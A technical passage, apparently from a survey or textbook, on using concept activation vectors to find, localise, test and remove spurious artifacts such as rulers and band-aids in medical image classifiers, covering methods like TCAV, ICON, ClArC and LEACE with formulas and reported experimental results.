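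An artifact's overlap with another feature is most serious when the diagnosis needs that feature. This may have happened in Pahde and colleagues' experiment with brightened X-rays. A ResNet18 corrected with the pattern-CAV had an accuracy of 0.67 on brightened test images, compared with 0.74 when corrected with the CAV from logistic regression. They suggest that other relevant signals may correlate with the artifact's direction. If the network uses some of the same neurons for brightness and bone, even a vector computed from perfect pairs will overlap with the signal for bone. Turning the vector away from that signal would protect the diagnosis but leave part of the artifact's effect in place.

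## Locating the artifact and testing whether the model uses it

A vector can represent brightness correctly even if the network doesn't use brightness to estimate bone age. Engineers therefore have to determine separately which images contain an artifact, where it is in each image, and whether the prediction depends on it.

### Ranking images by projection

To find more images with an artifact, an engineer can project each image's activation onto the CAV and sort the images by the result, $h^\top a(x)$. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) call this projection the bias score in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*. A person inspects the images at the top of the list and corrects their labels. The engineer then recomputes the vector from the corrected labels and ranks the images again. A few rounds of this can turn a handful of known examples into a labelled set.

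Filter-CAVs suit this task better than pattern-CAVs because the goal is to detect images that contain the artifact. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images contain it and the activations follow the earlier example with two neurons and correlated noise. To find 50 of the 100, a person would have to inspect about the top 150 images ranked by the filter, but about the top 1,000 ranked by the class-mean vector. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues accordingly rank images with SVM weights.

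They tested the ranking on VGG16 and ResNet50 with six artifacts. Three were in ISIC2019: band-aids, rulers and an inserted black circle, like the view through a microscope. The others were timestamps inserted into HyperKvasir's images from inside the digestive tract, and pacemakers and artificially increased brightness in CheXpert's chest X-rays. For each artifact, they compared the SVM's vector with the single neuron that worked best on validation images, using AUC and average precision, which is high when few clean images rank above those with the artifact.

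The vectors generally ranked unseen images better than the single neurons did, partly because a network can spread an artifact over several neurons and one neuron can respond to several unrelated features. The choice of layer also mattered. For example, vectors from layers near the output detected pacemakers, but vectors from early layers failed to. Some images without an artifact label scored highly because they contained a ruler or pacemaker that the annotators had missed. The test counts these images as errors, so it slightly understates how well the ranking works.

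Inspecting the top of the list in each round of ranking removes false positives, but artifact images near the bottom stay labeled as clean. If all the initial examples show pink band-aids, blue ones may rank low in every round, so the vector never represents them. Inspecting a random sample from the rest of the list would reveal these missed images.

### Clustering heatmaps to find candidates

Ranking only works once someone has noticed the artifact. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, helps with the step before that:

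1. Compute an attribution heatmap for every image of one class.
2. Measure how much each pair of heatmaps differs.
3. Apply spectral clustering, which links similar heatmaps and looks for groups with many links inside and few to the outside.
4. Have a person inspect the groups and decide whether any of them reflects an artifact.

SpRAy groups images by what the network relied on, so images with a band-aid may not form a group if the network ignores band-aids. Using one class at a time prevents the groups from just matching the classes. SpRAy's best-known finding is that a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark.

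The watermark was easy to find because it always appeared in the same place. Rulers appear in different positions, so their heatmaps have little in common pixel by pixel. In a ResNet50 trained on ISIC2019, Pahde and colleagues found a cluster for the microscope circle among the melanoma heatmaps, but images with rulers were scattered among the others. They then compared relevance after the third of the network's four main blocks, keeping only the largest value in each channel's grid. This discards position, and the images with rulers formed a cluster.

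Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, also clustered relevance inside the network. In a VGG-16 trained on skin lesions, they found an isolated group of images with band-aids. The group dissolved after they corrected the model, which suggests that it reflected the model's reliance on band-aids. In X-rays of children's hands, however, the same method missed the letter "L", a lead marker that radiologists place beside the hand to show which side of the body it is. The dataset scales all hands to a similar size, so the letter looks larger beside a young child's hand, and a network can estimate age from it. They found the letter instead by examining which image regions made individual neurons relevant to the prediction.

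*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* extends the search to neurons by clustering those that contribute to predictions in similar ways. In the ResNet50, this revealed small groups of neurons for rulers and for a bluish tint. But an artifact that dominates the predictions may not stand out as unusual, as with the timestamps in HyperKvasir. For such cases, Pahde and colleagues suggest also examining the typical ways the network arrives at a class. They warn that an unusual cluster can reflect valid but rarely used medical evidence, so a domain expert should judge it.

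### Tracing the vector's response back to pixels

Once an image is known to contain the artifact, the CAV can show where. The method in *Reveal to Revise* takes the projection $h^\top a(x)$ as the quantity to explain, in place of the network's prediction, and traces it back to the pixels with layer-wise relevance propagation:

1. Run the image through the network up to the chosen layer and record its activation $a(x)$.
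2. Multiply each neuron's activation by the matching entry of the vector. This gives the starting relevance $R = a(x) \circ h$, where $\circ$ denotes multiplication entry by entry.
3. Distribute this relevance backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels.
4. Choose a threshold and mark the pixels above it, which gives a mask of the artifact.

The entries of $R$ add up to $h^\top a(x)$, so the heatmap divides the projection among the pixels. The layers after the chosen one don't affect the heatmap, so it shows where the artifact is but not whether the prediction depends on it.

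*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* suggests setting the threshold with Otsu's method, which splits the pixel values into two groups that are each as uniform as possible. The method always produces a split, even if the image contains no artifact, so engineers should first find the affected images and compute masks only for those.

The mask also depends on the layer. In their VGG-16 examples, Pahde and colleagues used the fourth convolutional layer to locate band-aids, the sixth for skin markers, and the last for rulers and "L" markers. They took the vectors from linear classifiers.

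To measure accuracy, *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* uses the two inserted artifacts whose true position is known, the timestamps and the microscope circle. One measure is the share of the heatmap's relevance that falls on the true region. The other compares the mask $M$ with the true region $T$ by dividing the area they share by the area they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap T|}{|M \cup T|} .$$

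Pahde and colleagues tested different layers of VGG16 and ResNet50 for locating artifacts and ranking images. Middle layers worked best for locating the timestamp, and earlier layers for locating the microscope circle. The best layer for locating an artifact was not always the best for ranking images.

The IoU for the microscope circle was low at every layer because the networks mostly responded to its border. A mask that covers only a fifth of the true region has an IoU of at most 0.2, even when all of its relevance falls inside that region. Such a mask would be adequate for checking that a vector responds to the artifact, but would work poorly for cutting out the artifact and pasting it into other images.

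### Maps from class-mean vectors

ConEx, the method by Elisha and colleagues, locates concepts with class-mean vectors and doesn't trace the response back to the pixels. It first averages the vector over the grid, which leaves one weight $h_c$ per channel. The amount of the concept at grid position $p$ is then

$$M_p = \max\left(0,\ \sum_c h_c\, a_{cp}(x)\right).$$

ConEx applies the same calculation to the mean activation of the concept's examples, divides this map by the highest value in the result, and caps the scaled map at 1. A value near 1 means the concept is about as strong at that position as in a typical example, so engineers can compare maps between images. The map is only as fine as the layer's grid, which may be 7 by 7 or 14 by 14.

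To link the concept to the prediction, ConEx multiplies the map at each position by that position's relevance to a class, counting only channels in which the concept's weight is positive. The product is large only where the concept is present and the network used that part of the image. ConEx then sets the concept's region to zero and measures the relative fall in the predicted probability of the class. This fall determines the concept's weight in a final map that combines all the concepts of the class.

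An engineer looking for artifacts could use these maps, but not ConEx's method for choosing concepts. ConEx takes candidate concepts from textual descriptions of each class and filters them partly by how well their outlines cover the object. A ruler beside a mole would probably fail at both stages, so the engineer would have to supply the ruler vector, as in Visual-TCAV. That earlier method, by De Santis and colleagues, also builds maps from class-mean vectors, but the user chooses the concepts and example images.

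### Relevance on the artifact as a test of reliance

With a mask, an engineer can also test whether a prediction depends on the artifact by computing an ordinary heatmap for the prediction and measuring the share of relevance inside the mask. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues did this for their uncorrected VGG-16, which had 80.1% accuracy on the original test images. They also measured its accuracy after pasting each artifact into those images.

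| Artifact | Share of relevance on the artifact | Accuracy with the artifact pasted in |
|---|---|---|
| Band-aid | 45.5% | 71.5% |
| Ruler | 24.2% | 68.7% |
| Skin marker | 18.4% | 71.8% |

Rulers caused the largest loss of accuracy even though they received only about half as much relevance as band-aids. The two measures can disagree because relevance divides up the evidence for a prediction and doesn't show whether the prediction would change without the artifact. Some of the accuracy loss may also come from pasted artifacts covering part of the lesion.

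### The TCAV score

The TCAV score tests reliance by moving activations along the CAV, so it needs no mask and works for artifacts without a location, such as brightness. Let $\tilde f$ be the model head's output for one class. The sensitivity of image $x$ is the rate at which this output changes as the activation moves along $h$:

$$S(x) = \nabla_a \tilde f(a(x))^\top h .$$

The score is the share of the images $X^+$ with the concept for which the sensitivity is positive:

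$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X^+ : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X^+|} .$$

A score near 1 means moving towards the concept raises the class's output for almost every image, and a score near 0 means it almost never does. People usually read 0.5 as no influence. Kim and colleagues originally computed the score on images of the class rather than images with the concept.

Pahde and colleagues use an example with two neurons to show how a wrong direction distorts the result. Their model has weights $(1, -1)$, so it subtracts the second activation from the first. The artifact's direction is $(1, 1)$, which means that it raises both activations equally, and its true influence is

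$$(1, -1)\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = 0 .$$

Class means recover the direction $(1, 1)$ at any noise angle, apart from sampling error, so the pattern-CAV gives a sensitivity of zero. The filter's answer depends on the noise. Suppose that each neuron has independent noise of variance 0.1 and that another source adds noise of variance 1 to the first neuron only. This source runs at 45 degrees to the artifact. The ideal filter is then

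$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix}0.09\\1\end{pmatrix},$$

and the sensitivity is $0.09 - 1 = -0.91$. If the extra noise is in the second neuron instead, the filter becomes $(1, 0.09)$ and the sensitivity is $+0.91$. The same harmless artifact thus appears to count strongly against the class or strongly for it. Since a linear model has the same gradient for every image, the TCAV score is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

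### Testing the score on synthetic birds

Researchers rarely know which features a real network uses, so Pahde and colleagues used FunnyBirds, where a single part defines each class and the network must use it. They computed TCAV scores for the defining parts at the last convolutional layer and reported their distance from 0.5, so the best possible result is 0.5.

Pattern-CAVs reached this maximum in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, averaged over the ten classes. CAVs from lasso, logistic and ridge regression and from an SVM did not fully reflect these two networks' dependence on the parts. In ResNet18, every kind of CAV reached the maximum.

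Sensitivity maps explain the difference. At a convolutional layer, $S(x)$ is a sum over all grid positions. For the wings in VGG16, the pattern-CAV gave positive values on the wing and little elsewhere. The SVM's CAV also gave negative values across much of the image, which could outweigh the positive values on the wing and make the total negative. ResNet18 didn't localise the parts at this layer. Its sensitivity was positive at all 49 positions for every kind of CAV, so no negative values could outweigh the positive ones. The team saw similar behaviour in ResNeXt50 and ReXNet100.

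They also refitted each CAV 500 times on random subsets and tested whether its scores differed from 0.5. Almost all did, including those from filter-CAVs. Either kind of vector would therefore usually have been enough to tell correctly whether a part had some influence, but not necessarily the sign of that influence.

The test measures distance from 0.5, which treats scores of 0 and 1 the same, so a vector that gets the sign wrong for every image would also achieve the maximum. The maps make this unlikely for the pattern-CAVs. The test also can't show how often each kind of CAV gives false positives, because every concept in it influences its class. Only the two-neuron example covers a concept without influence.

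### Coin flips for neutral concepts

The TCAV score is unreliable for concepts that don't influence the model, even when the vector is right on average. In the two-neuron example, class means from a finite sample might give $(1.01, 1)$ or $(1, 1.01)$, with sensitivities of $+0.01$ and $-0.01$. Both are close to the true value of zero, but the score depends only on the sign, so it is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A sensitivity of exactly zero would also give a score of 0, since the definition counts only positive values.

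Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, analyse this problem. For one image, they treat the sensitivity from a CAV based on $N$ examples as a normal variable with mean $\mu$, the true sensitivity, and variance $\sigma^2/N$. The probability of a positive sign is

$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt N\,\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

and the variance of the image's 0-or-1 vote is $p(1-p)$. For a neutral concept, $\mu = 0$ and $p = 0.5$, whatever the value of $N$. The variance stays at 1/4, the highest possible for a quantity between 0 and 1. More examples bring the sensitivity closer to zero without making its sign any more predictable. Averaging over many images doesn't necessarily help either, because the votes all depend on the same vector and can flip together.

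The usual remedy, which Kim and colleagues proposed, is to divide the examples into batches, compute a CAV from each and average the scores. This reduces the variance for neutral concepts. But each CAV is computed from fewer examples, which moves the scores of concepts with a real influence towards 0.5.

Schnoor and colleagues instead compute one CAV from all the examples and replace each hard vote with a graded one:

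$$\Phi\left(\kappa\,\frac{S(x)}{\tau(x)}\right).$$

Here $\tau(x)$ is the standard error of the sensitivity, and $\kappa$ controls how sharply the vote changes as the sensitivity crosses zero. With $\kappa = 1$, the vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming all values were equally plausible beforehand. With $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{k-1}$, the average score matches that of $k$ batches, and its variance is no larger.

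For a class-mean vector, the standard error is easy to compute. If $z$ is the gradient for image $x$, the sensitivity is the difference between two averages:

$$S(x) = z^\top \bar a^+ - z^\top \bar a^- .$$

An engineer can project all example activations onto $z$, calculate the variances $v^+$ and $v^-$ of the projections with and without the artifact, and use the ordinary standard error of a difference of means:

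$$\tau(x) = \sqrt{\frac{v^+}{n^+} + \frac{v^-}{n^-}} .$$

The table shows the results of Schnoor and colleagues' formulas for 400 examples and five batches. The weak concept's true sensitivity is two standard errors above zero.

| Method | Standard deviation, neutral concept | Average score, weak concept |
|---|---|---|
| One CAV, hard votes | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Five CAVs, averaged hard votes | 0.22 | 0.81 |
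| One CAV, graded votes, $\kappa = 1/2$ | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| One CAV, graded votes, $\kappa = 1$ | 0.29 | 0.92 |

The team also tested the scores on a ResNet-18, using pattern-CAVs for attributes of birds in photographs. They used ten attributes, ten species and up to 400 examples, and redrew the examples 250 times in each setting. The scores varied most with hard votes from one CAV and least with graded votes at $\kappa = 1/2$. The ranking of the attributes by score barely changed between methods, so graded votes mainly help with borderline concepts.

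Graded votes can't correct for attributes being more common in some species than in others. A reference vector computed from all birds with and without an attribute therefore also contains features of the species where that attribute is common. In these experiments, the team also computed a second vector by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species and averaging the differences. The two vectors sometimes gave considerably different shares of images with positive sensitivity.

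### Scores that absorb other concepts

The effect of such contamination on the sensitivity follows from the earlier formula for class means with accompanying features. If the gradient is $z$, then

$$S(x) = z^\top h^* + \sum_j (p_j^+ - p_j^-)\, z^\top c_j .$$

Suppose a network ignores timestamps, so $z^\top h^* = 0$, but uses the microscope circle as a sign of melanoma. If the circle appears in 80% of the images with a timestamp and 20% of the others, the timestamp's sensitivity is 0.6 times the circle's. The timestamp then receives a TCAV score near 1 although it has no influence, and collecting more examples only makes this wrong result look more certain.

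Rane and colleagues argue that any method that scores concepts one at a time has this problem. They tested this claim on the VGG-16 described earlier that had learned to use the microscope circle and whose training data contained no timestamps. They created test sets in which the correlation between timestamp and circle rose from 0.32 to 0.95, and computed scores for nine artifacts and nine diagnosis labels, scaled to add up to 100%.

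The timestamp's score should have been 0%. A CAV computed from covariances, like the pattern-CAV, gave it about 9%, more than the 5.6% it would get from an equal split among the 18 concepts. With a classifier's CAV, the score varied between 0.5% and 11% across test sets. Using only examples from the melanoma class would not have helped, because the timestamps appeared with the circle within that class.

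Another test used a network that had never seen the circle in training, and test sets in which the correlation between the circle and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The scores from both CAVs stayed high.

Rane and colleagues propose an alternative, ICON decomposition, which considers all labelled concepts together. It uses partial least squares, a regression method for data with many correlated variables, to combine the concept labels and the diagnosis into uncorrelated components. It then divides each component's explained variance among the concepts. If several concepts could account for the same variance, ICON assigns it to the strongest contributor. It also reports the variance that no labelled concept explains.

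ICON assigned the timestamp a share of less than 1% in the first test. In the second test, it assigned the circle less than 1% in the last two layers. ICON also tracked how much the networks really relied on the circle. Across ten networks trained with the circle in 0% to 90% of the melanoma images, the circle's share at the output rose from about 0% to 43%.

The team compared ICON with seven other methods on simulated images, where they could measure each concept's true importance by changing that concept. They measured error as the total variation distance, the share of importance that a method assigns to the wrong concepts. In the layer before the output, the error was 0.22 for ICON and 0.39 for the best alternative. At the output itself, partial $R^2$, a standard regression measure, had a slightly lower error than ICON (0.14 against 0.15).

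ICON needs labels for the correlated concepts. Without a label for the microscope circle, ICON would attribute some of the circle's variance to the timestamp and leave the rest unexplained. The rule for shared variance can also make an artifact look harmless if the network uses it together with a stronger, correlated one.

If an engineer can insert the artifact into images, there is a more direct test that needs no vector. It compares the model's output for the same image with and without the artifact:

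$$\tilde f(a(x^+)) - \tilde f(a(x^-)) .$$

For a small change, this difference is approximately the gradient multiplied by the paired difference, which is the sensitivity along the artifact's true direction. The two can differ when the change is larger, because the gradient describes the model's behaviour only near the original activation. The direct comparison includes the full effect of the artifact and any editing traces.

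## Removing the artifact's direction from the activations

Anders and colleagues introduced two versions of class artifact compensation (ClArC) to correct a model that relies on an artifact. P-ClArC removes every activation's component along the artifact's vector and needs no training. A-ClArC adds the artifact to activations and fine-tunes the model head until the artifact no longer helps it predict the label.

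### A model of what the artifact does

Both methods start from an artifact model, a function that estimates how an activation changes when someone adds or removes the artifact. Anders and colleagues fit a function $F$ that adds it by comparing every activation $a_i^-$ without the artifact to every activation $a_j^+$ with it:

$$\min_F\ \frac{1}{n^- n^+}\sum_i\sum_j \left\lVert F(a_i^-) - a_j^+ \right\rVert^2 .$$

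If $F$ adds the same vector to every activation, so that $F(a) = a + h$, setting the derivative to zero gives $h = \bar a^+ - \bar a^-$. The class-mean vector is therefore the best artifact model of this form. Anders and colleagues used it only for their example with points in a plane, and used an SVM's filter-CAV for networks.

They also replaced addition with projection. Subtracting $h$ would correct an image with the artifact but overcorrect one without it, and nobody labels the images a model receives in use. Let $v$ be the CAV scaled to length 1. P-ClArC replaces each activation $a$ with

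$$a' = a - v\,v^\top (a - \bar a^-) .$$

The factor $v^\top(a - \bar a^-)$ measures how far the activation lies from the artifact-free mean in the direction of $v$, and the formula moves it back by that distance. Every activation then has the same component along $v$, while all perpendicular components keep their values. The engineer inserts this step between the feature extractor and the head. If the head is linear, with weights $w$ and constant $b$, changing these parameters has the same effect:

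$$w' = w - v\,v^\top w, \qquad b' = b + (w^\top v)(v^\top \bar a^-).$$

The correction leaves the activations of clean images nearly unchanged only if they all have nearly the same component along $v$. That requires the network to encode everything other than the artifact in directions perpendicular to $v$, which Anders and colleagues call a strong assumption.

### Fine-tuning the head with added artifacts

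A-ClArC uses the same formula with the other class mean:

$$a' = a - v\,v^\top (a - \bar a^+) .$$

This gives an activation the component along $v$ that is typical of images with the artifact. During fine-tuning, the engineer applies this change to randomly chosen images of every class. In a skin-cancer model, the band-aid's component would then appear with melanomas as well as moles, so using it would do little to improve the head's predictions, and the head could learn to rely on other features.

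The layers that produce the activations must stay fixed during this training, because the vector describes how the artifact changes the activations those layers compute now. If their weights changed, a real band-aid could shift the activations in a new direction, and adding the old vector would no longer imitate a band-aid. The head might then learn to ignore the old direction and still use the new one. P-ClArC changes no weights in the feature extractor, but an engineer who later retrains those layers has to recompute the vector.

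### The original experiments

Anders and colleagues first tested the idea behind A-ClArC without a CAV, on the handwritten digits dataset MNIST. They trained ten networks, each on data in which 20% of the images of one digit had a distinctive colour. All reached about 99% accuracy on test images with the same pattern of colouring. When every test image had the colour, some networks fell to about 10%, the accuracy a network gets by always predicting the coloured digit. The team then trained the networks further with 20% of all digits coloured, and accuracy on fully coloured test sets came close to 99%.

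They tested the version with CAVs on a VGG-16 and 100 classes of everyday photographs. They fine-tuned the model for ten epochs, mixing the CAV into the activations with a probability of 50%, and compared it with a model fine-tuned in the same way without the CAV. The two were equally accurate on ordinary images, but the A-ClArC model was far more accurate when the team mixed the CAV into the activations of every test image. Correction worked best at the input for simple artifacts, such as a puzzle pattern overlaid on the picture, and at a late layer for mannequin heads. Heatmaps showed that the model still used part of one artifact, a coloured pattern on photographs of ocarinas.

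The team tested P-ClArC on skin lesions by adding the band-aid CAV to the activations of ISIC2019 images at layer 10 of a VGG-16. The average probability of the true class fell from 0.97 to 0.11, and the probability of melanocytic nevus, the class with the band-aids, rose from 0.51 to 0.94. P-ClArC brought both almost back to their original values. At layer 4, for example, it raised the probability of the true class from 0.30 to 0.96.

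This recovery is weak evidence that P-ClArC removes band-aids, because the team added and removed the same vector. For any number $c$,

$$(a + c\,v) - v\,v^\top(a + c\,v - \bar a^-) = a - v\,v^\top(a - \bar a^-),$$

so the projection cancels whatever anyone adds along $v$, even if $v$ has nothing to do with band-aids. The result shows mainly that the projection did little harm to the images. At the input layer, Anders and colleagues judged the CAV to be meaningless, yet P-ClArC still raised the probability of the true class from 0.38 to 0.83. They therefore also examined heatmaps of real band-aid images. After the correction at layer 10, relevance moved from the band-aids to the moles.

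P-ClArC worked less well on Adience, a collection of face photographs in which shirt collars appear mostly on men. The original model predicted gender with 94.02% accuracy. At layer 10, the correction fixed 8.4% of the wrong predictions for men and 3.1% of those for women, but it also reversed 0.4% of the correct predictions for men and 0.9% of those for women. Overall accuracy fell because most of the original predictions had been correct. The team had computed the collar vector only from photographs of men, and heatmaps showed that it also responded to uncovered ears. In photographs of women, it sometimes responded to long hair or a pearl necklace as if they were collars.

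### What each vector leaves behind

The example with two neurons and correlated noise shows how the choice of vector affects the correction. The artifact shifts the activation by $(1, 0)$. The best classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, are $(0.77, -0.64)$. Projecting out this direction leaves

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} - 0.77\begin{pmatrix}0.77\\-0.64\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.41\\0.49\end{pmatrix},$$

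a shift of length 0.64. Projecting out the class-mean direction, $(1, 0)$, leaves nothing.

Projecting out the filter also makes the second neuron respond to the artifact, which now raises that neuron's activation by 0.49. A head that used only that neuron would depend on the artifact after the correction but not before.

A-ClArC has the same weakness. If fine-tuning makes a linear head completely insensitive to the filter direction, its weights end up parallel to $(0.64, 0.77)$, so the real artifact still changes the output by 0.64 times the length of the weight vector. With the class-mean vector, the weights end up parallel to $(0, 1)$ and the artifact has no effect.

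If the cosine similarity between the vector and an image's paired difference is $c$, projecting out the vector leaves a fraction $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$ of that difference's length. Even a similarity of 0.9 leaves 44%.

### When no linear classifier can find the artifact

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that such a removal is complete exactly when the two class means are equal. Here, "complete" means that no linear predictor of the artifact from the activations can have a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any loss that is convex in the predictor's score, as in logistic regression or an SVM.

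One implication follows from Jensen's inequality, since the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. The average loss over images with the artifact is at least the loss at their average score, $w^\top \bar a^+ + b$, and the same holds for the other images with $w^\top \bar a^- + b$. If the means coincide, the two average scores are equal, and always predicting that score does at least as well as the linear classifier.

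For the other direction, start logistic regression from the best constant, which assigns every image the probability $\pi^+$, the share of images with the artifact. The gradient of the expected loss with respect to the weights is

$$\mathbb E\left[(\pi^+ - t)\,a\right] = -\pi^+\pi^-\left(\bar a^+ - \bar a^-\right).$$

If the means differ, this gradient isn't zero, so a small step along the class-mean vector improves on the constant.

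Projecting out the class-mean direction removes the entire difference between the means, so it meets the theorem's condition. Projecting out the filter in the example leaves part of that difference, and a linear classifier can still detect the artifact with an AUC of 0.67. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) tries to remove what is left by training a new classifier after each projection and projecting out its weights too. When Belrose and colleagues used INLP to remove part-of-speech information from a language model's activations, 20 rounds deleted 360 dimensions and still left some of the information, while their own method deleted 17 dimensions.

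That method, also called LEACE, makes the smallest change that satisfies the theorem, measured by mean squared distance. For a yes/no label, its formula reduces to

$$a' = a - h\,\frac{w^\top(a - \bar a)}{w^\top h}, \qquad w = \Sigma_x^{-1} h ,$$

where $h$ is the class-mean vector, $\bar a$ is the mean over all images and $\Sigma_x$ is their covariance matrix. LEACE measures the artifact with a filter, $w$, and removes it along the pattern, $h$. In the two-neuron example with equally many images in each class, the mean squared change is 0.43, compared with 0.85 for an orthogonal projection onto the same overall mean. The difference arises because LEACE uses the second neuron to estimate how much of the first neuron's activation is shared noise, and keeps that part.

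The theorem has several limits:

- The model head is usually nonlinear. Suppose that pink band-aids raise a neuron's activation by 1 and equally common blue ones lower it by 1. The class means coincide, but a head with two rectifiers can compute the absolute value and detect both colours.
- *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal means don't make every linear score uninformative when AUC is the measure. If a score is 0 for all clean images, 1 for 90% of the artifact images and −9 for the rest, both means are 0, but the AUC is 0.9.
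- Equal means over the whole dataset don't imply equal means within each diagnosis, a distinction that the same paper draws. If the class-mean vector for a timestamp also contains features of melanoma, projecting it out can leave a difference between melanomas with and without a timestamp.

If the vector is computed from melanomas alone, removing its direction equalises the mean activations of melanomas with and without the artifact. Across the whole dataset, the means of images with and without the artifact can still differ because one group contains more melanomas, but a diagnostic model should keep that difference.

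### Damage to clean images

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that other features survive. P-ClArC gives all images the same component along $v$, which removes any valid information in that component. In the two-neuron example, the first neuron has a variance of 0.6 among clean images, and projecting out $(1, 0)$ reduces that variance to zero. A head that used this variation to recognise melanoma would lose it, even though the vector describes the artifact perfectly.

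Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, looked for such overlap in trained networks. They generated two classes of synthetic birds, 0 and 1, placed a green box in a third of the class 0 training images, and relabelled those images as class 1. In a ResNet18 trained on these data, ordinary class 1 birds without a box had large components along the box's vector. The network had learned to use the box as evidence for class 1, and it represented the box and class 1 in similar directions. In a model trained on ISIC2019, the vector for light reflections also responded to pale skin and white patches, which may matter for the diagnosis.

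The overlap between an artifact's vector and a class's mean feature direction was strongest in an EfficientNet-B0 trained on ten classes of birds, with ten different background objects as artifacts for one class. The cosine similarity between the two reached 0.90.

### Suppressing only when a condition is met

Bareeva and colleagues responded with R-ClArC, which applies the projection only when there is reason to expect a benefit:

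1. Run the image through the network as usual.
2. Check a condition for each known artifact.
3. If the condition holds for any of them, remove those artifacts from the activation and run the model head again. Otherwise, keep the original prediction.

The team tested three conditions. The class condition is met when the model predicts a class associated with the artifact, the artifact condition is met when a detector finds the artifact, and the combined condition is met when both happen. They also suggest, but don't test, checking whether the artifact is relevant to the prediction or asking an expert.

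When several artifacts need removing, projecting out their vectors one after another may fail, because removing the second can restore part of the first unless the two are perpendicular. R-ClArC therefore removes them together. With the vectors as the columns of a matrix $V$, the correction is

$$a' = a - V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top(a - \bar a^-),$$

where $\bar a^-$ now averages over images with none of these artifacts. This is the smallest change that gives the activation the same components along all the vectors as that mean.

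Bareeva and colleagues detected artifacts with linear SVMs and suppressed them with pattern-CAVs. LEACE similarly uses a filter to measure the artifact and a pattern to remove it. The team computed each pattern-CAV from 1,000 images with the artifact inserted and 1,000 without it. For reflections in VGG16, the pattern-CAV's alignment was 0.92, against 0.18 for an SVM trained on the same images. For band-aids, the pattern-CAV's alignment was only 0.59. At that cosine similarity, the projection leaves 81% of the length of an image's shift.

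Class means did much worse in EfficientNet-B0 with naturally occurring artifacts. For reflections, the pattern-CAV's alignment was 0.33 and the SVM's was 0.42. For band-aids, they were −0.08 and 0.08, so neither vector was usable. The class means probably included features of the diagnoses that these artifacts accompany.

In the ResNet18 with the green box, P-ClArC reduced accuracy on clean birds from 98.8% to 40.1% because it pushed class 1 birds into class 0. With the artifact condition, clean accuracy was 97.6%, and accuracy on images with the box rose from 12.1% to 97.0%. However, the reported scores imply that every test image with the box showed a class 0 bird, so a projection that pushes all such images into class 0 would score well on this test even if it didn't preserve the bird's features. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the combined condition preserved clean accuracy but left accuracy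 on images with the box at 27.3% and 6.1%.

On the dataset with ten artifacts, adding a condition limited how often the projection did damage but did not make it less harmful when it ran. In EfficientNet-B0, P-ClArC lowered clean accuracy from 86.6% to 10.7%. The combined condition kept clean accuracy at 83.4%, but accuracy on images with artifacts still fell from 97.0% to 1.5%. The shortcut contributed to the original 97.0%, but losing it does not explain a result far below the 10% expected from guessing.

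On ISIC2019, the team corrected for band-aids, skin markers and reflections. The table gives percentage accuracy, first on clean test images and then on test images with a reflection pasted into each.

| Correction | ResNet18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 / 50.1 | 79.5 / 20.1 | 85.3 / 57.9 |
| P-ClArC | 61.0 / 45.1 | 63.8 / 56.8 | 51.5 / 51.7 |
| R-ClArC, class condition | 83.3 / 59.5 | 78.2 / 47.7 | 78.6 / 65.7 |
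| R-ClArC, artifact condition | 83.0 / 46.2 | 79.2 / 27.6 | 83.5 / 59.8 |
| R-ClArC, combined condition | 83.0 / 50.3 | 79.2 / 27.4 | 84.4 / 63.0 |

P-ClArC seriously reduced all three networks' performance on clean images. EfficientNet-B0 had a clean accuracy of 51.5% and an average F1 score of 8.5%, where the average gives each class equal weight. A model that assigned every image to the most common diagnosis would score about the same on both measures. R-ClArC avoided most of this loss, and the class condition gave it the largest gains on images with reflections.

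In VGG16, P-ClArC was still the best correction for images with reflections, at 56.8% compared with 27.6% with the artifact condition. Bareeva and colleagues attribute such gaps to conditions that fail to trigger the correction. The SVM identified reflections with 93.4% accuracy on held-out images, but it was trained on natural reflections and may have missed many of the pasted ones.

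## How the corrections compare with other methods

Most of the experiments so far compared ClArC methods with each other or with an uncorrected model. Delzer and Bender also compared two of them, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, with methods that use no vector. P-ClArC projects the artifact's direction out of the activations. RR-ClArC fine-tunes the model with an added penalty on how strongly its output changes along the CAV. They deliberately made the test difficult by using few images, a very strong correlation between artifact and label, and the same correlation in the validation set.

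### Three methods without a vector

If rulers usually appear alongside melanomas, the most informative images are melanomas without a ruler and moles with one. In a two-class task, combining the class and artifact labels gives four groups, and these two are the minority groups. The three other methods are all designed to increase these groups' influence on the classifier.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, on a small set with the same number of images from each group. It assumes that the network has already learned the valid feature and that only the last layer gives the artifact too much weight.

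Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) trains the whole network and gives more weight to groups where the loss has been high. It needs strong regularisation, because a large network can otherwise memorise the few images in the minority groups.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) creates new training images. A generative model slightly alters each training image until the classifier's prediction changes, and a teacher judges whether the class has really changed. For example, if a smile classifier relies on a watermark, the altered image may show a bolder watermark and the same straight face. The teacher judges that the face is not smiling, so CFKD adds the image to the training set with its original label. This adds images to the minority groups without anyone having to name the artifact.

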